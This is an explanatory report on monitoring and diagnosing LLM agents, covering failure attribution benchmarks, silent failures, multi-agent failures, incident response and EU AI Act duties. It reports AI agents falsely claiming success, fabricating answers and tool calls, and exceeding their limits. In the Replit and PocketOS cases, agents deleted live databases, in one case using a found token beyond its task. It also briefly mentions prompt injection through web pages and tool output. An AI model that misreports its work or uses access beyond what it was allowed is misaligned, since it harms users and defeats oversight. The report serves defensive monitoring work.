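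Memory failures can occur because many harnesses drop the oldest messages when a conversation gets too long, but models may also overlook details in the middle of a long text that they have in full. An agent that searches stored documents can retrieve an irrelevant one, or a correct one that conflicts with what the model learned in training. Security failures can start outside the agent, when an attacker plants instructions in a message, a web page or a tool's output.

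One run can contain several kinds of failure, and the trace may show only the last. Li and colleagues sorted failed runs by their most obvious symptom. On average across 14 models, the agent failed to recover from a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup in 80% of these runs. In another 10%, the agent made a wrong change that the system accepted, such as updating the wrong record. The same symptom can have different causes. For example, a lookup can fail because the tool is broken or because the agent invented the order number ten steps earlier.

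### Finding the step that caused a failure

Failure attribution means tracing a failure back to the component and step responsible. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark to test it. Like the AgentOps survey, the paper defines a faulty step as one whose correction would have made the run succeed. If there are several, the benchmark uses the earliest.

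The benchmark has 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total identifying the agent and step responsible for each failure, or nearly half an hour per failure, and were unsure about 15–30% of their initial answers. The team then tested language models on the same task in three ways: reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly splitting it and choosing the half that seemed to contain the error. The highest accuracies were 53.5% for the responsible agent and 14.2% for the exact step.

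Accuracy has since improved a lot. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) reported finding the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the right step in 52.7%. Better models explain part of the improvement. With GLM-5.2, the model used for those figures, the old method of choosing halves finds the right step in 31.5% of cases.

DeFA first maps which earlier results each step used. It then identifies steps that may have broken the task's requirements, traces where each error came from and what it affected, and chooses the step whose correction would most plausibly have made the run succeed. In one example, an agent retrieved a correct ranking of films at step 12. At step 16, another agent left out *Demon Slayer* when comparing two rankings, so step 19 gave a total of five shared films instead of six. DeFA correctly traced the wrong total to step 16.

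The results vary widely between benchmarks.

| Benchmark and method | Source of errors | Mean steps in benchmark | Agent or role correct | Exact step correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best 2025 results | Ordinary failures | 22 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, DeFA | Ordinary failures | 22 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro (text sample), DeFA | Injected | 7.5 | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| LongRCA Bench, best method | Ordinary failures | 156 | 51.1% | 24.1% |

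The high scores on Who&When Pro should be treated with caution because injected errors can be easy to recognise. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's 12,326 failed runs come from injecting an error into successful runs and keeping those that then failed, which makes the correct answer clear. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier that assessed each step without comparing it with the rest of the run. In two of the benchmark's eight text systems, it found the faulty step 95–100% of the time.

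In one of those systems, the agent's recorded reasoning almost always stopped at the injected error. Models fine-tuned on that system's labels scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps. Judge models without this fine-tuning lost at most nine points. DeFA also uses models without it, so its score may not depend on where the reasoning stops, but Xu and Gao didn't test this.

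Performance on injected errors may not carry over to natural ones. On another benchmark, AFTraj, a classifier that read only the words of the current step found 66% of injected errors and 20% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of injected errors and 55% of natural ones. The shop should therefore test any attribution tool on its own past failures as well as on planted ones.

Finding the source of a failure is much harder in long runs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs, with a median of 48 steps after the original error. The best method tested named the right role in 51.1% of cases, but always blaming the most common role for each type of task would have been right in 40.3%. The full comparison used only DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so a stronger model might do better.

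People also struggle with long runs. When two annotators independently examined the same run, they chose the same role as the cause in 66.1% of pairs and the same step in 40.3%. This is partly because a bad instruction and its faithful execution can both look like the cause, so low scores don't always mean a method has missed something obvious.

The refund service has only one agent, so the shop only needs to find the step where it went wrong. DeFA comes within three steps of the correct one in about 72% of Who&When cases, which could save staff from reading a whole trace. The shop can then test the suggestion by correcting that step in a simulation and continuing the run from there. If several such reruns succeed, the diagnosis is probably right. All these benchmarks start with runs that are known to have failed, so attribution can't help with a wrong refund that nobody has noticed.

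### What companies do in practice

Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2026) studied how organisations build and check agents. They interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners, focusing on 86 deployed systems, some of which were pilots. Not everyone answered every question.

| Finding | Share | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs at most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey answers |
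| Team uses human evaluation | 74% | 31 survey answers |
| Team uses a judge model | 52% | 31 survey answers |
| Team works without a formal benchmark | 75% | 20 interviewed teams |

The paper concludes that teams rely mainly on human evaluation, but respondents could name more than one method, and many combined human evaluation with judge models. With only 31 answers, the 74% figure for human evaluation has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Respondents also came largely from the researchers' professional networks and events, so they may not be typical.

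Stopping an agent after ten steps for human review limits how far errors can build up. At 99% accuracy per step, about 90% of runs would still be free of errors at that point. But the reviewer must be able to see the mistakes, and one who reads only the agent's final message would accept a false report of a refund. Several teams also restricted what their agents could do, for instance by giving them read-only access or running their changes in a sandbox first.

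The ten-step limit is probably the most outdated finding. Developers now train models specifically for long-running tasks, as OpenAI did with the model whose internal use it paused in 2026. Longer runs give an error more time to spread before anyone looks, and the LongRCA results suggest that people will also have more trouble identifying its source.

Teams without a benchmark mostly relied on A/B tests and feedback from users or experts. Some said public data didn't exist for their field, or that each client needed different tests. One team spent months collecting and labelling examples. Coding agents are easier to check because programmers can compile the code and run tests within minutes. By contrast, a team whose agent handled insurance approvals learned of mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays to patients' approvals.

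## Finding failures that no single check reports

Some failures are never investigated because nobody notices them. A silent failure produces no usable alarm, either because every check reports success or because the error signal is lost before it reaches a person. An emergent failure arises from the interaction of components that each meet their own requirements. Emergent failures are often silent because a check on a single component passes as long as that component meets its requirements.

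### How errors get lost

A wrong tool result can look exactly like a right one. In an example from Ye and Dang's *SilentProbe* (2026), a search filtered by job seniority and company size found 28,417 results. With "vice_president" in place of the service's term, "vp", it found none. With a hyphen instead of a comma in the size range, it found 160,884, the same number as with no size limit. Every response carried a success code. The refund agent could make the same mistake when it looks up a customer's earlier claims. If it searches for "refunded" but the order system's term is "refund_paid", it gets an empty list and treats a frequent claimant as a first-time claimant.

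In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested which faults mislead agents most. They planted faults in the files, databases and web services that four agents used for 30 tasks, then compared the agents' final answers from 2,100 runs with the correct ones. The table shows four of the nine kinds of fault.

| What the tool did | Correct answer | Wrong answer stated as fact | Admitted failure or gave no result |
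|---|---|---|---|
| Returned part of the data, with no error | 40% | 38% | 22% |
| Returned garbled data | 56% | 16% | 28% |
| Timed out | 60% | 15% | 25% |
| Denied permission | 7% | 15% | 78% |

An agent that is refused access usually reports it, but an agent that receives only half of a sales table can add up those rows and present the result as the full total. One answer gave total revenue "across all rows" as $32,000, when the full table came to $48,750. None of the four models was among the strongest available, so stronger ones may do better, but accuracy and honesty didn't always go together. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right nearly as often as DeepSeek-V4 (63% against 68%), but stated wrong answers as fact more than three times as often (19% against 5.5%).

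The software around the model can also fail to report errors. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 silent failures in a personal assistant that Wu built and runs. The assistant has about 40 scheduled jobs and sends messages over WhatsApp and Discord.

| Mechanism | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The live computer behaves differently from the developer's | 1 | An invalid character stopped a monitoring script for seven days |
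| The code relies on a wrong assumption | 4 | The model left out one line of its output, so every later field was misread |
| Software swallows the error or removes its cause | 5 | A summary counted checks that failed but not checks that crashed |
| The system turns the error into a plausible story | 4 | Error messages became an industry analysis |
| A step never happened, or a diagnostic tool was blocked | 8 | A daily job never ran because nobody added it to the schedule |

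Software swallows an exception, a program's signal that something has gone wrong, when it catches the signal and continues without reporting it. It can also pass on the error but lose the explanation. Wu's evening digest failed two days in a row with the message "502: Bad Gateway" because daytime jobs had used up a supplier's free quota. The supplier's response gave this cause, but three layers of software each dropped part of the explanation.

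The industry analysis began with a stray character in some scraped text, which cut a request short. The server returned an error message, and a logging function printed it into the output that the next program read as notes. The assistant's language model, which was instructed to look for patterns in the notes, found lines such as "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" and wrote about a "Hugging Face platform crisis". The user received this as a routine digest. The most important repair was a single symbol that sent log messages to a separate channel.

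It is hard to notice a job that never runs, because it leaves no log to search, or one that falsely reports success, because its log looks fine. When the model call in Wu's weekly review failed, a fallback script sent out leftover headings and recorded the call as successful. Agents also falsely report success themselves. Besides the customer-service runs, Advani examined failed tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps. Of the failed tasks on which agents had recorded either success or failure, they had recorded success on 76%, though the models were old ones such as GPT-4o.

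### What studies of silent failures found

Wu's 22 incidents occurred over eight weeks in 2026. By the end, the assistant had 4,286 unit tests (automatic tests of single pieces of code) and 827 other checks, and nearly all passed during most of the incidents. A person reading the assistant's output noticed about 70% of the failures.

The failures went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. In the 13-hour case, the assistant saved a note saying "task complete" in a file whose name happened to be reserved. Any text in that file made the assistant answer with a code meaning "nothing to report", and other software deleted the code before sending the message, so the user got no replies. In the 60-day case, the operating system had blocked backups to an external drive. It had also blocked the tools Wu used to investigate, and their empty results suggested that nothing was wrong.

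These figures come from one system, and Wu classified the incidents with help from Claude, without independent reviewers. The unit tests caught almost none of the failures partly because of how Wu chose the cases, since a fault that a test caught in time didn't count as a silent failure. The 70% may also reflect an unusually attentive owner. The data leave out failures that nobody had noticed by the end of the study, so some failures may have gone undetected for more than 60 days.

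In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) looked for silent failures in code written by agents. They gave 150 security-focused tasks to seven agent frameworks, which produced 1,030 usable traces. In 170 of these, the code ran and passed the available tests but had a security weakness. In one task, the agent had to stop outsiders from running commands on a server. It added a length check and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous command in place. The code passed because the tests used only harmless inputs.

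Several frameworks had a reviewer agent, but it rarely flagged the weakness in these 170 cases. The 170 exclude any weakness that a reviewer caught and had repaired, so they don't show how often reviewers fail overall. The share of traces with a silent failure (17%) isn't a general rate either, because the team chose later tasks partly to find more examples of particular patterns, and 39 of the 170 cases were partial repairs whose danger was less certain. Every framework ran on GPT-4o-mini, all the code was Python, and the study covered only security.

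*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 255 user reports of bugs in two coding agents, Codex and Gemini-CLI, and two toolkits for building agents, LangChain and CrewAI. The study was limited to bugs that appeared only when the model gave a particular response and the harness handled it badly.

| Symptom | Codex | Gemini-CLI | LangChain | CrewAI | Total |
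|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent error | 56 | 33 | 5 | 14 | 108 |
| Crash | 2 | 23 | 37 | 9 | 71 |
| Visible error message in the output | 6 | 14 | 2 | 12 | 34 |
| Retry loop | 11 | 18 | 3 | 1 | 33 |
| Hang | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

In one silent error, Codex described opening a browser's developer tools and checking a request, but it had no access to those tools and the log contained no such calls. Most of the bugs in LangChain caused crashes. LangChain usually stopped with an error when a model's reply didn't fit the expected format, while other harnesses sometimes continued. So how often failures are silent depends partly on the harness, which a developer can change.

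Public reports are a biased sample because users can report only what they notice, and the team kept only reports that had attracted enough discussion or a proposed fix. Even so, silent errors were the most common symptom. The three studies show that silent failures happen and how, but the shop can't learn from them what share of its own successful-looking runs are wrong.

### Failures between agents

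Suppose the shop adds agents for stock, pricing, payments and approvals. The new failures mostly occur where one agent's output becomes another's input.

A faulty handoff loses or distorts information. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, gives the example of a chatbot that asks a booking agent for flights to Sydney without mentioning the departure city. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive at head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. If the request had been a form with a blank for the departure airport, the booking agent could have stopped and asked.

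A loop can form when two agents keep returning the same task to each other. In one Codex case, a main agent created a helper and gave it a copy of the whole conversation. The helper treated the main agent's instructions as its own and tried to create helpers too. *DIG to Heal* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes duplicated work, stalled tasks and lost subtasks among agents that have no fixed roles.

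Messages can also multiply. Suppose each of five agents has a rule to tell the other four about any news it receives. One announcement produces 4 messages, then 16, then 64, and by the sixth round 4,096, even though every agent has followed its rule. A limit on messages per request would stop this, as would a rule against forwarding news an agent has already seen.

Agents can spread wrong information through shared files without sending each other messages. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies work together. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it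 wasn't real.

A second agent's approval adds little if both agents rely on the same source. If the order record has the wrong delivery date, the refund agent and the approval agent will both wrongly decide that a claim is late. Using a different model for the approval agent won't help, because the fault is in the record.

*Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (Han, 2026) studied a similar problem in controlled tests. In one task, two independent reports, each with a weight of two, supported the right answer, while two copies of a single news story, each with a weight of three, supported a wrong one. Under the rules, copies counted only once, which would give the right answer a lead of 4 to 3. In one run the system counted both copies, putting the wrong answer ahead by 6 to 4, but the agent that made the final decision spotted the duplication and answered correctly. Han broke the rules for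 accepting evidence in 72 runs, and the final answer was still right in 43 of them, so checking only the answers would have missed the broken rule in those 43 runs.

When a multi-agent run fails, the first mistake may matter less than what the agents do next. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examined 3,211 failed runs and concluded that failures of repair, verification and agreement did more to cause them than isolated first errors.

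### A loss that no agent causes alone

In this invented case, all three agents follow their rules:

- The refund agent gives a full refund for any undamaged item that a customer returns within 30 days.
- The stock agent adds returned items to the stock count, and orders one new item for each one the shop sends out.
- The pricing agent cuts the price of an item by £3 in any week when there is too much of it in stock, but never below what the shop paid.

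A shop buys lamps for £72 each and sells them for £100. It has slightly too many in stock, so its pricing agent cuts the price. Some recent customers notice, buy a second lamp at the lower price and return the first for a full refund. The stock agent orders a replacement for every lamp sent out, so the returned lamps are surplus. Stock rises, and the pricing agent cuts the price again.

Suppose 100 new customers buy a lamp every week, whatever the price. Each returned lamp costs £12 in postage and repacking, and the customer who returns it bought it three weeks earlier, at the price charged then.

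| Week | Price | Lamps sent out | Lamps returned | Lamps kept by customers | Profit after returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | £2,800 |
| 5 | £88 | 130 | 30 | 100 | £970 |
| 9 | £76 | 160 | 60 | 100 | −£860 |

In week 9, the new customers bring in £400 (100 × £4). The 60 returning customers each get back £85 and pay £76, which costs the shop £540. Handling their returns costs another £720.

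Each agent's own indicators look good. Every refund follows the policy, goes to the right account and matches the order record. The stock count agrees with what is on the shelves. The pricing agent always sells above cost, and the number of lamps shipped has risen by 60%. A judge model could read every trace without finding a mistake.

The problem shows up in the system-wide profit after refunds, returns and handling. By week 5 it has fallen by nearly two-thirds, but an alarm set to go off only at a loss would not have gone off yet. Profit falls because the price drops while the number of lamps that customers keep stays at 100. None of the three agents needs either total for its own work, so the shop has to assign someone to track both.

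### Comparing reports with independent records

Besides checking the end state of each run, the shop can match the refunds its agent reported against the bank's list of payments every night. It can also compare the jobs that should have run with those that did, to catch any that nobody scheduled. Wu's assistant now makes this comparison automatically. The alarm must not depend on the system it monitors, as Wu learned from a nine-hour outage in which three separate alarms failed.

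Advani's customer-service data gives some evidence that independent checking helps. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, only 3% of failed runs ended in a false claim of success, compared with nearly half in the airline and retail tasks. But the telecom tasks also differed in other ways, so the checking may not explain the whole gap.

Kaynar and colleagues tested such checks by adding a monitor that compared the values in the agent's answer with the tools' outputs and had the agent correct any mismatch. A stronger language model also checked for problems during each run. The share of runs ending in a wrong answer stated as fact fell from 17.3% to 10.8%, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. The remaining failures are unsurprising, because an answer can match a tool's output even when that output is incomplete.

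When a result fails a consistency check, the harness should decide what happens next instead of only warning the agent. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), agents that received a plain warning about a failed check still reported the result in 64.4% of those runs. The outcome depended far less on the model when the harness decided what to do with the failed result. If the shop's order system returns an impossible total, for example, the harness should stop the refund.

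Internal records also help diagnose failures between agents. Han asked a language model to identify which rule had been broken in 288 runs. The model was right in 26% of them when it could read only the agents' statements and final action, and in 63% when it could also read internal records, such as what each agent had received. But in another test, when Han removed the decisive records, the model still gave a definite verdict in 75% of cases where the right answer was "unknown". The shop should treat such a diagnosis as a lead to check.

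### Planting known faults

A check that never raises an alarm may be working, or it may be broken. A team can find out by planting a fault and seeing whether the check reports it. Wu did this with each new check, and one of them missed the fault. The investigation found that 67 existing checks had been running an empty line of code for months and passing every time.

The same method can test human reviewers. Reid and colleagues recommend slipping known errors into the cases sent to them for approval and counting how many they catch. If the shop's staff catch 14 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval from about 46% to 88%. That estimate is precise enough to show that the staff miss many errors, but not to detect a modest decline in the catch rate from one month to the next.

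A shop testing its agent needs to plant several kinds of fault, including denied permissions, incomplete lists, old prices and conflicting records. In Kaynar's tests, an agent that was denied permission admitted failure 78% of the time, so planting only that kind of fault would make the shop's agent seem more honest than it is. The shop should run these tests in a copy of the system, or use cases that staff can withdraw before any money moves.

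Planted faults can only test for problems somebody has thought of. When Wu reviewed 15 incidents, the checks already in place would have fully caught none and given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had considered that type of problem. The checks Wu added afterwards would have largely blocked a repeat of 13 of the 15. Planted faults may also be easier to spot than natural ones, as they were in the attribution benchmarks, so a catch rate measured with planted faults is probably too high.

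### Reading successful runs

To find types of failure that nobody has thought of, someone has to read runs that passed every check. If staff read only failed runs and complaints, they will never see a wrong refund that pleased the customer. Bai and colleagues confirmed 170 weaknesses, all in code that a test-based benchmark would count as a success. Cao's team found that many τ-bench successes broke a rule.

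Suppose the agent completes 9,600 apparently successful runs in a month. Staff check a random 100 of them against the payment records and find two wrong refunds. The estimate is 2%, or about 190 wrong refunds a month, but the 95% interval runs from about 20 to about 680. Even if staff had found none, there could still be wrong refunds among the runs they didn't check.

The estimate is useful, but the reader may learn more from the two cases. For instance, once staff know that the agent misreads "refund_paid", they can write a rule that checks every run for that mistake. Wu sets aside half an hour a week to read the assistant's output as a user would, with no programming allowed, and reports that this kept finding more problems than the automated checks did. Wu also has a language model criticise the previous day's output. This check has found real faults, including a fabrication, but has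 had bugs of its own and once wrongly flagged a message as cut short.

The evidence for this practice is limited. Wu's account is one person's experience, and Cao's figures come from simulated customers. Neither shows how many silent failures a company's staff would find per hour of reading, or how many they would read without noticing.

### Testing and tracking the whole system

Testing each agent alone would not reveal the lamp problem. Reid and colleagues recommend running the agents together, set up as they will be in practice, in an isolated copy of their environment and letting them interact over many rounds. The test should start with a few agents and limited powers, then gradually add more of both. Testers should also introduce faults into the exchanges between agents, such as a delayed reply or a corrupted message, and measure whether the system contains the damage or makes it worse.

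Some failures take time to develop, so the length of the test matters. A one-week test of the lamp agents would show a small price cut and a few returns. The behavior of the simulated customers matters just as much. If none of them bought a second lamp so they could return the first, a year-long simulation could show no loss.

Reid and colleagues give several reasons why such tests are still weak. The number of possible situations grows quickly with the number of agents, and the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, so each test needs many repetitions. Agents adapt to one another, and the set of agents may change after release. To keep costs down, testers use simplified simulations, which may behave differently from the real system. Their report recommends whole-system tests but does not measure how many failures these tests prevent.

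Some problems between agents show up in the pattern of their messages. Yang and colleagues build a graph of which agent's messages triggered which other agent's work, and use it to detect duplicated or stalled work while the system runs. They report fewer errors and better efficiency, especially on difficult tasks with many agents. But the lamp agents exchange information in an orderly way, so their graph would look normal.

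The shop therefore also needs to track totals after release, such as profit after returns, stock bought minus stock sold, messages per request, and the number of agents running at once. Small losses can add up for months without any single day looking unusual. Suppose refunds and returns cost the shop £4,000 a day on average, with a standard deviation (typical daily variation) of £400, and a fault adds £200 a day. An alarm set at £5,200 a day would take about 160 days on average to go off.

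A cumulative sum, a long-established method from factory quality control, adds up the excess instead:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 4,000 − 100)

Here xₜ is the cost on day *t*, and Sₜ is the running excess, which starts at zero. The 100 is an allowance that lets Sₜ drift back towards zero when costs are normal. An alarm that goes off when Sₜ passes £3,200 detects the fault after about 29 days on average.

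| Alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the fault | Loss by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day above £5,200 | About 2 years | 160 days | £32,000 |
| Cumulative sum above £3,200 | About 2 years | 29 days | £5,800 |

These figures assume that daily costs are independent and follow a bell curve around a stable average. Real costs rise after Christmas and during sales, so the shop would have to adjust the expected cost for the season. If it keeps updating the average from recent weeks, a slow loss will become part of the baseline and never trigger the alarm. The calculation is standard, but there is little published evidence on how well such totals reveal failures among language-model agents. A total also leaves out harm that nobody has quantified, such as customers gradually losing trust in the shop.

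### Are emergent failures just design faults?

A sceptic could say that the lamp problem is not emergent, because somebody wrote a pricing rule that ignored returns and a careful designer would have noticed. On this view, calling a failure emergent makes a bad specification sound unavoidable, and the shop should write better rules instead of buying tools to study how its agents interact.

MAST, the best-known classification of these failures, partly supports the sceptic. Cemri and colleagues published it in 2025 after analysing more than 1,600 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks, and it sorts 14 types of failure into three groups. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), about 42% of failures in one breakdown came from specification and system design, such as unclear roles or no rule for when to stop. Another 37% came from misalignment between agents, such as lost information or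 conflicting assumptions, and the rest came from poor checking of the result or stopping at the wrong time.

The largest group is therefore made up of ordinary design faults, and the other groups may contain more of them. A handoff that loses the departure airport counts as a failure between agents, but the designer could have prevented it with a required field. However, *Beyond the Leaderboard* reports that changes to prompts and protocols weren't enough to fix the failures in MAST, which required deeper changes to the system's structure.

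The percentages can't settle the argument, because MAST sorts failures by what went wrong, not by whether anyone could have predicted them. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a developer can't use MAST to predict from a system's design which of the 14 failures are likely. The traces also came mostly from benchmark tasks with visible failures, so they provide little evidence about losses that build up over weeks while every task succeeds.

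The sceptic is probably right about most repairs. The shop could fix the lamp problem with one line telling the pricing agent to ignore returned stock, or by refunding only the current price if a customer buys the same item again. But tests of individual components can all miss a fault that is obvious afterwards. Wu found that the assistant's failures came from combinations of simple parts that nobody had thought to test together. Better specifications reduce these failures, but whole-system checks are still needed to find the rest.

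The design argument also suggests using fewer agents, which is a cheaper remedy. *Beyond the Leaderboard* notes that several agents often perform little better than one. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* cites a study in which single agents with the same tools and information often matched or beat groups at much lower cost. Before the shop builds a simulation of its refund, stock and pricing agents, it should ask whether ordinary code could set the prices.

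## Responding to incidents and meeting legal duties to monitor

Suppose the shop's nightly comparison with the bank's records shows that the refund agent refunded 40 orders twice, at a cost of £1,600. The check has worked, but the agent is still paying refunds and nobody knows why it paid these twice.

### From alarm to closure

1. Decide how serious the incident is. The head of payments needs to know how much harm there is, how many people it affects, whether it is continuing and whether the shop can undo it. The cause can wait. A loss of £1,600 is small, but it is still growing, so someone has to act that night.
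2. Limit or stop the system. The shop can withdraw the agent's access to `issue_refund` and let it go on answering questions while staff pay refunds by hand. If nobody can tell which part is at fault, the shop should stop the whole agent, although customers with valid claims will then have to wait.
3. Preserve the evidence. Staff suspend the automatic deletion of traces, and copy the order and payment records before anyone corrects them.
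4. Undo the effects, as far as possible.
5. Inform the people affected, including those who haven't noticed.
6. Find the cause, then search older runs for the same fault. Here the payment system sometimes took 31 seconds to reply, and the harness gave up after 30 and tried again. The repair is to give each refund a unique number, so that the payment system ignores a repeated request.
7. Add a test, in this case a simulated payment system that replies late. The old version should fail the test, because otherwise the test may not detect the fault. The shop can close the incident once it has dealt with every customer and the nightly comparison has been clean for, say, two weeks.

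The stop in the second step has to work from outside the agent, for example by cancelling its key to the payment system, because the agent may not follow an instruction to stop. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a declared freeze on all changes. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports the loss of data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

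### Why actions are hard to undo

The shop can restore an old model version by replacing the current files with saved ones. But an agent's actions change things outside the shop's control, and other people then act on the results.

| Action | Remedy | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entry in an order record | Restore the old value from the trace | Decisions that staff made after reading it |
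| Refund paid twice | Ask the customer to return the money | The customer has spent it, or refuses |
| Email with the wrong deadline | Send a correction | The customer has already thrown the lamp away |
| Another customer's record opened | None | Someone has seen private data |
| Data deleted | Restore a backup | Everything entered since the backup is missing |

Staff usually have to reverse a run's actions from last to first, since later ones depend on earlier ones. Before each reversal, they should check that nobody has changed the record in the meantime. Restoring the whole order database to its state before the fault would be quicker, but it would erase every correct order since then, and the database would no longer match the bank's records.

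An action is much easier to cancel before it takes effect. If the shop holds each refund for an hour, it can withdraw a faulty one at no cost, though customers get their money slightly later.

### Permissions, spending limits and approval

Permissions determine what the agent can do. The refund agent needs a key that can refund the card used for an order, but not one that can change bank details or delete records.

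A spending limit caps a loss even if nobody notices the error. Suppose the agent pays 300 refunds a day, averaging £40, and the shop sets a daily limit of £20,000. If a fault doubled every refund, the agent would hit the limit after 250 refunds, having overpaid £10,000. But a fault that added £5 to each refund would cost the shop £1,500 a day without ever reaching the limit.

Human approval can catch errors that are within the limits if the person looks carefully, but research on other repeated warnings isn't encouraging. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, found that clinicians overrode 49–96% of alerts. Many of the alerts were irrelevant, so overriding them was often correct, but a person who is usually right to click "continue" has little reason to read the next warning closely. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe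 and Felt, 2013) found that people clicked through browser warnings about insecure connections about 70% of the time in Chrome and 33% in Firefox. The gap suggests that a warning's design matters, although the two browsers also had different users. Neither study involved AI agents.

A case from February 2026 shows how approval can fail even when someone is watching. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by alexeyondata, describes using Claude Code to manage a course platform's servers through Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes servers according to a file listing what exists. The owner had changed computers and left that file behind, so the agent created duplicates of existing equipment. While the agent was removing the duplicates, the owner gave it an archive from the old computer. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current file with the old one, which described the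 live platform.

The agent then wrote that it would run `terraform destroy`, because this would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting items one by one. This seemed logical to the owner, who let the agent continue. The command deleted the live database, which held two and a half years of students' work, and its automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that the owner couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later.

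The owner had seen the command but not what it would delete. An approval request should therefore state the effect, such as "delete the live database, 1.9 million rows", and ordinary software, not the agent, should determine that effect. For refunds, the request should show the amount, the order and any earlier payment, taken directly from the shop's records.

The shop also has to keep the number of requests manageable. At two minutes each, approving all 10,000 requests a month would take 333 hours. Approving only the 500 above £200 would take about 17 hours. The shop can then plant errors to measure how many mistakes the staff catch.

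Backups protect against deletion only if the agent can't delete them too and someone has tested restoring them. The owner of the course platform now keeps copies outside Terraform's control. Every night, software builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a query to check that it works. The owner also runs every destructive command by hand.

### The PocketOS deletion

A data deletion in April 2026 is better documented than the Replit case because both the customer and its hosting company published accounts. The customer, PocketOS, makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. Its founder, Crane, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* about 30 hours after the deletion, before anyone had recovered the data. Abdelwahab gave the hosting company Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

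The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. While working in a staging environment, a copy used for trying out changes, it ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. In an unrelated file, it found a token, a kind of password for software, that PocketOS had created to manage web addresses but that also allowed deletions. The agent used the token to send one command, which deleted the live database within nine seconds.

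| Safeguard | Did it exist? | Why it didn't prevent the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions against destructive commands | Yes | Nothing enforced them |
| Separate staging environment | Yes | The token also worked on live data |
| Token limited to one task | Disputed | This token had access to the whole account |
| Delay before deletion | Only in Railway's web dashboard, for 48 hours | The agent used the programming interface, which deleted at once |
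| Backups | Yes | They disappeared from the customer's view along with the database |

Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. According to Abdelwahab, Railway offered narrower tokens, but the process for creating a token didn't make it clear which kind to choose. Both agree that there was no delay before the deletion took effect. A delay would probably have made it a minor incident. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its API and now delays the deletion of backups too.

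The morning after the data loss, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. The payment company was still charging some newer customers whose accounts were missing from the restored database. Railway eventually recovered all the data.

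When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken, and Crane published the list as a confession. The list is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can write a plausible explanation of its mistakes whether or not it matches what led to them. The command log and the token's permissions are much better evidence.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act's main monitoring duties apply to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. The shop's refund service probably isn't high-risk, but a system that decided which customers could buy on credit probably would be.

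The European Union amended the AI Act in July 2026, delaying the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). Earlier guides, including those from the law firm Jones Walker (2025) and the European Commission (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025), give the old date of August 2026 for the start of incident reporting.

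The amendment leaves some doubt about when providers' monitoring duties take effect. It postpones the sections that define high-risk systems and set deployers' duties, but sets no later date for Articles 72 and 73, which cover providers' monitoring and incident reports. Formally, those two articles have applied since 2 August 2026. But they bind only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk don't apply yet. The two articles will most likely have no practical effect until those rules apply. The Commission's template for monitoring plans isn't due until 2 September 2027.

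Systems already in use before the new dates are mostly exempt from these duties unless their design changes significantly. A model could therefore lose accuracy through drift for years without becoming subject to them. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

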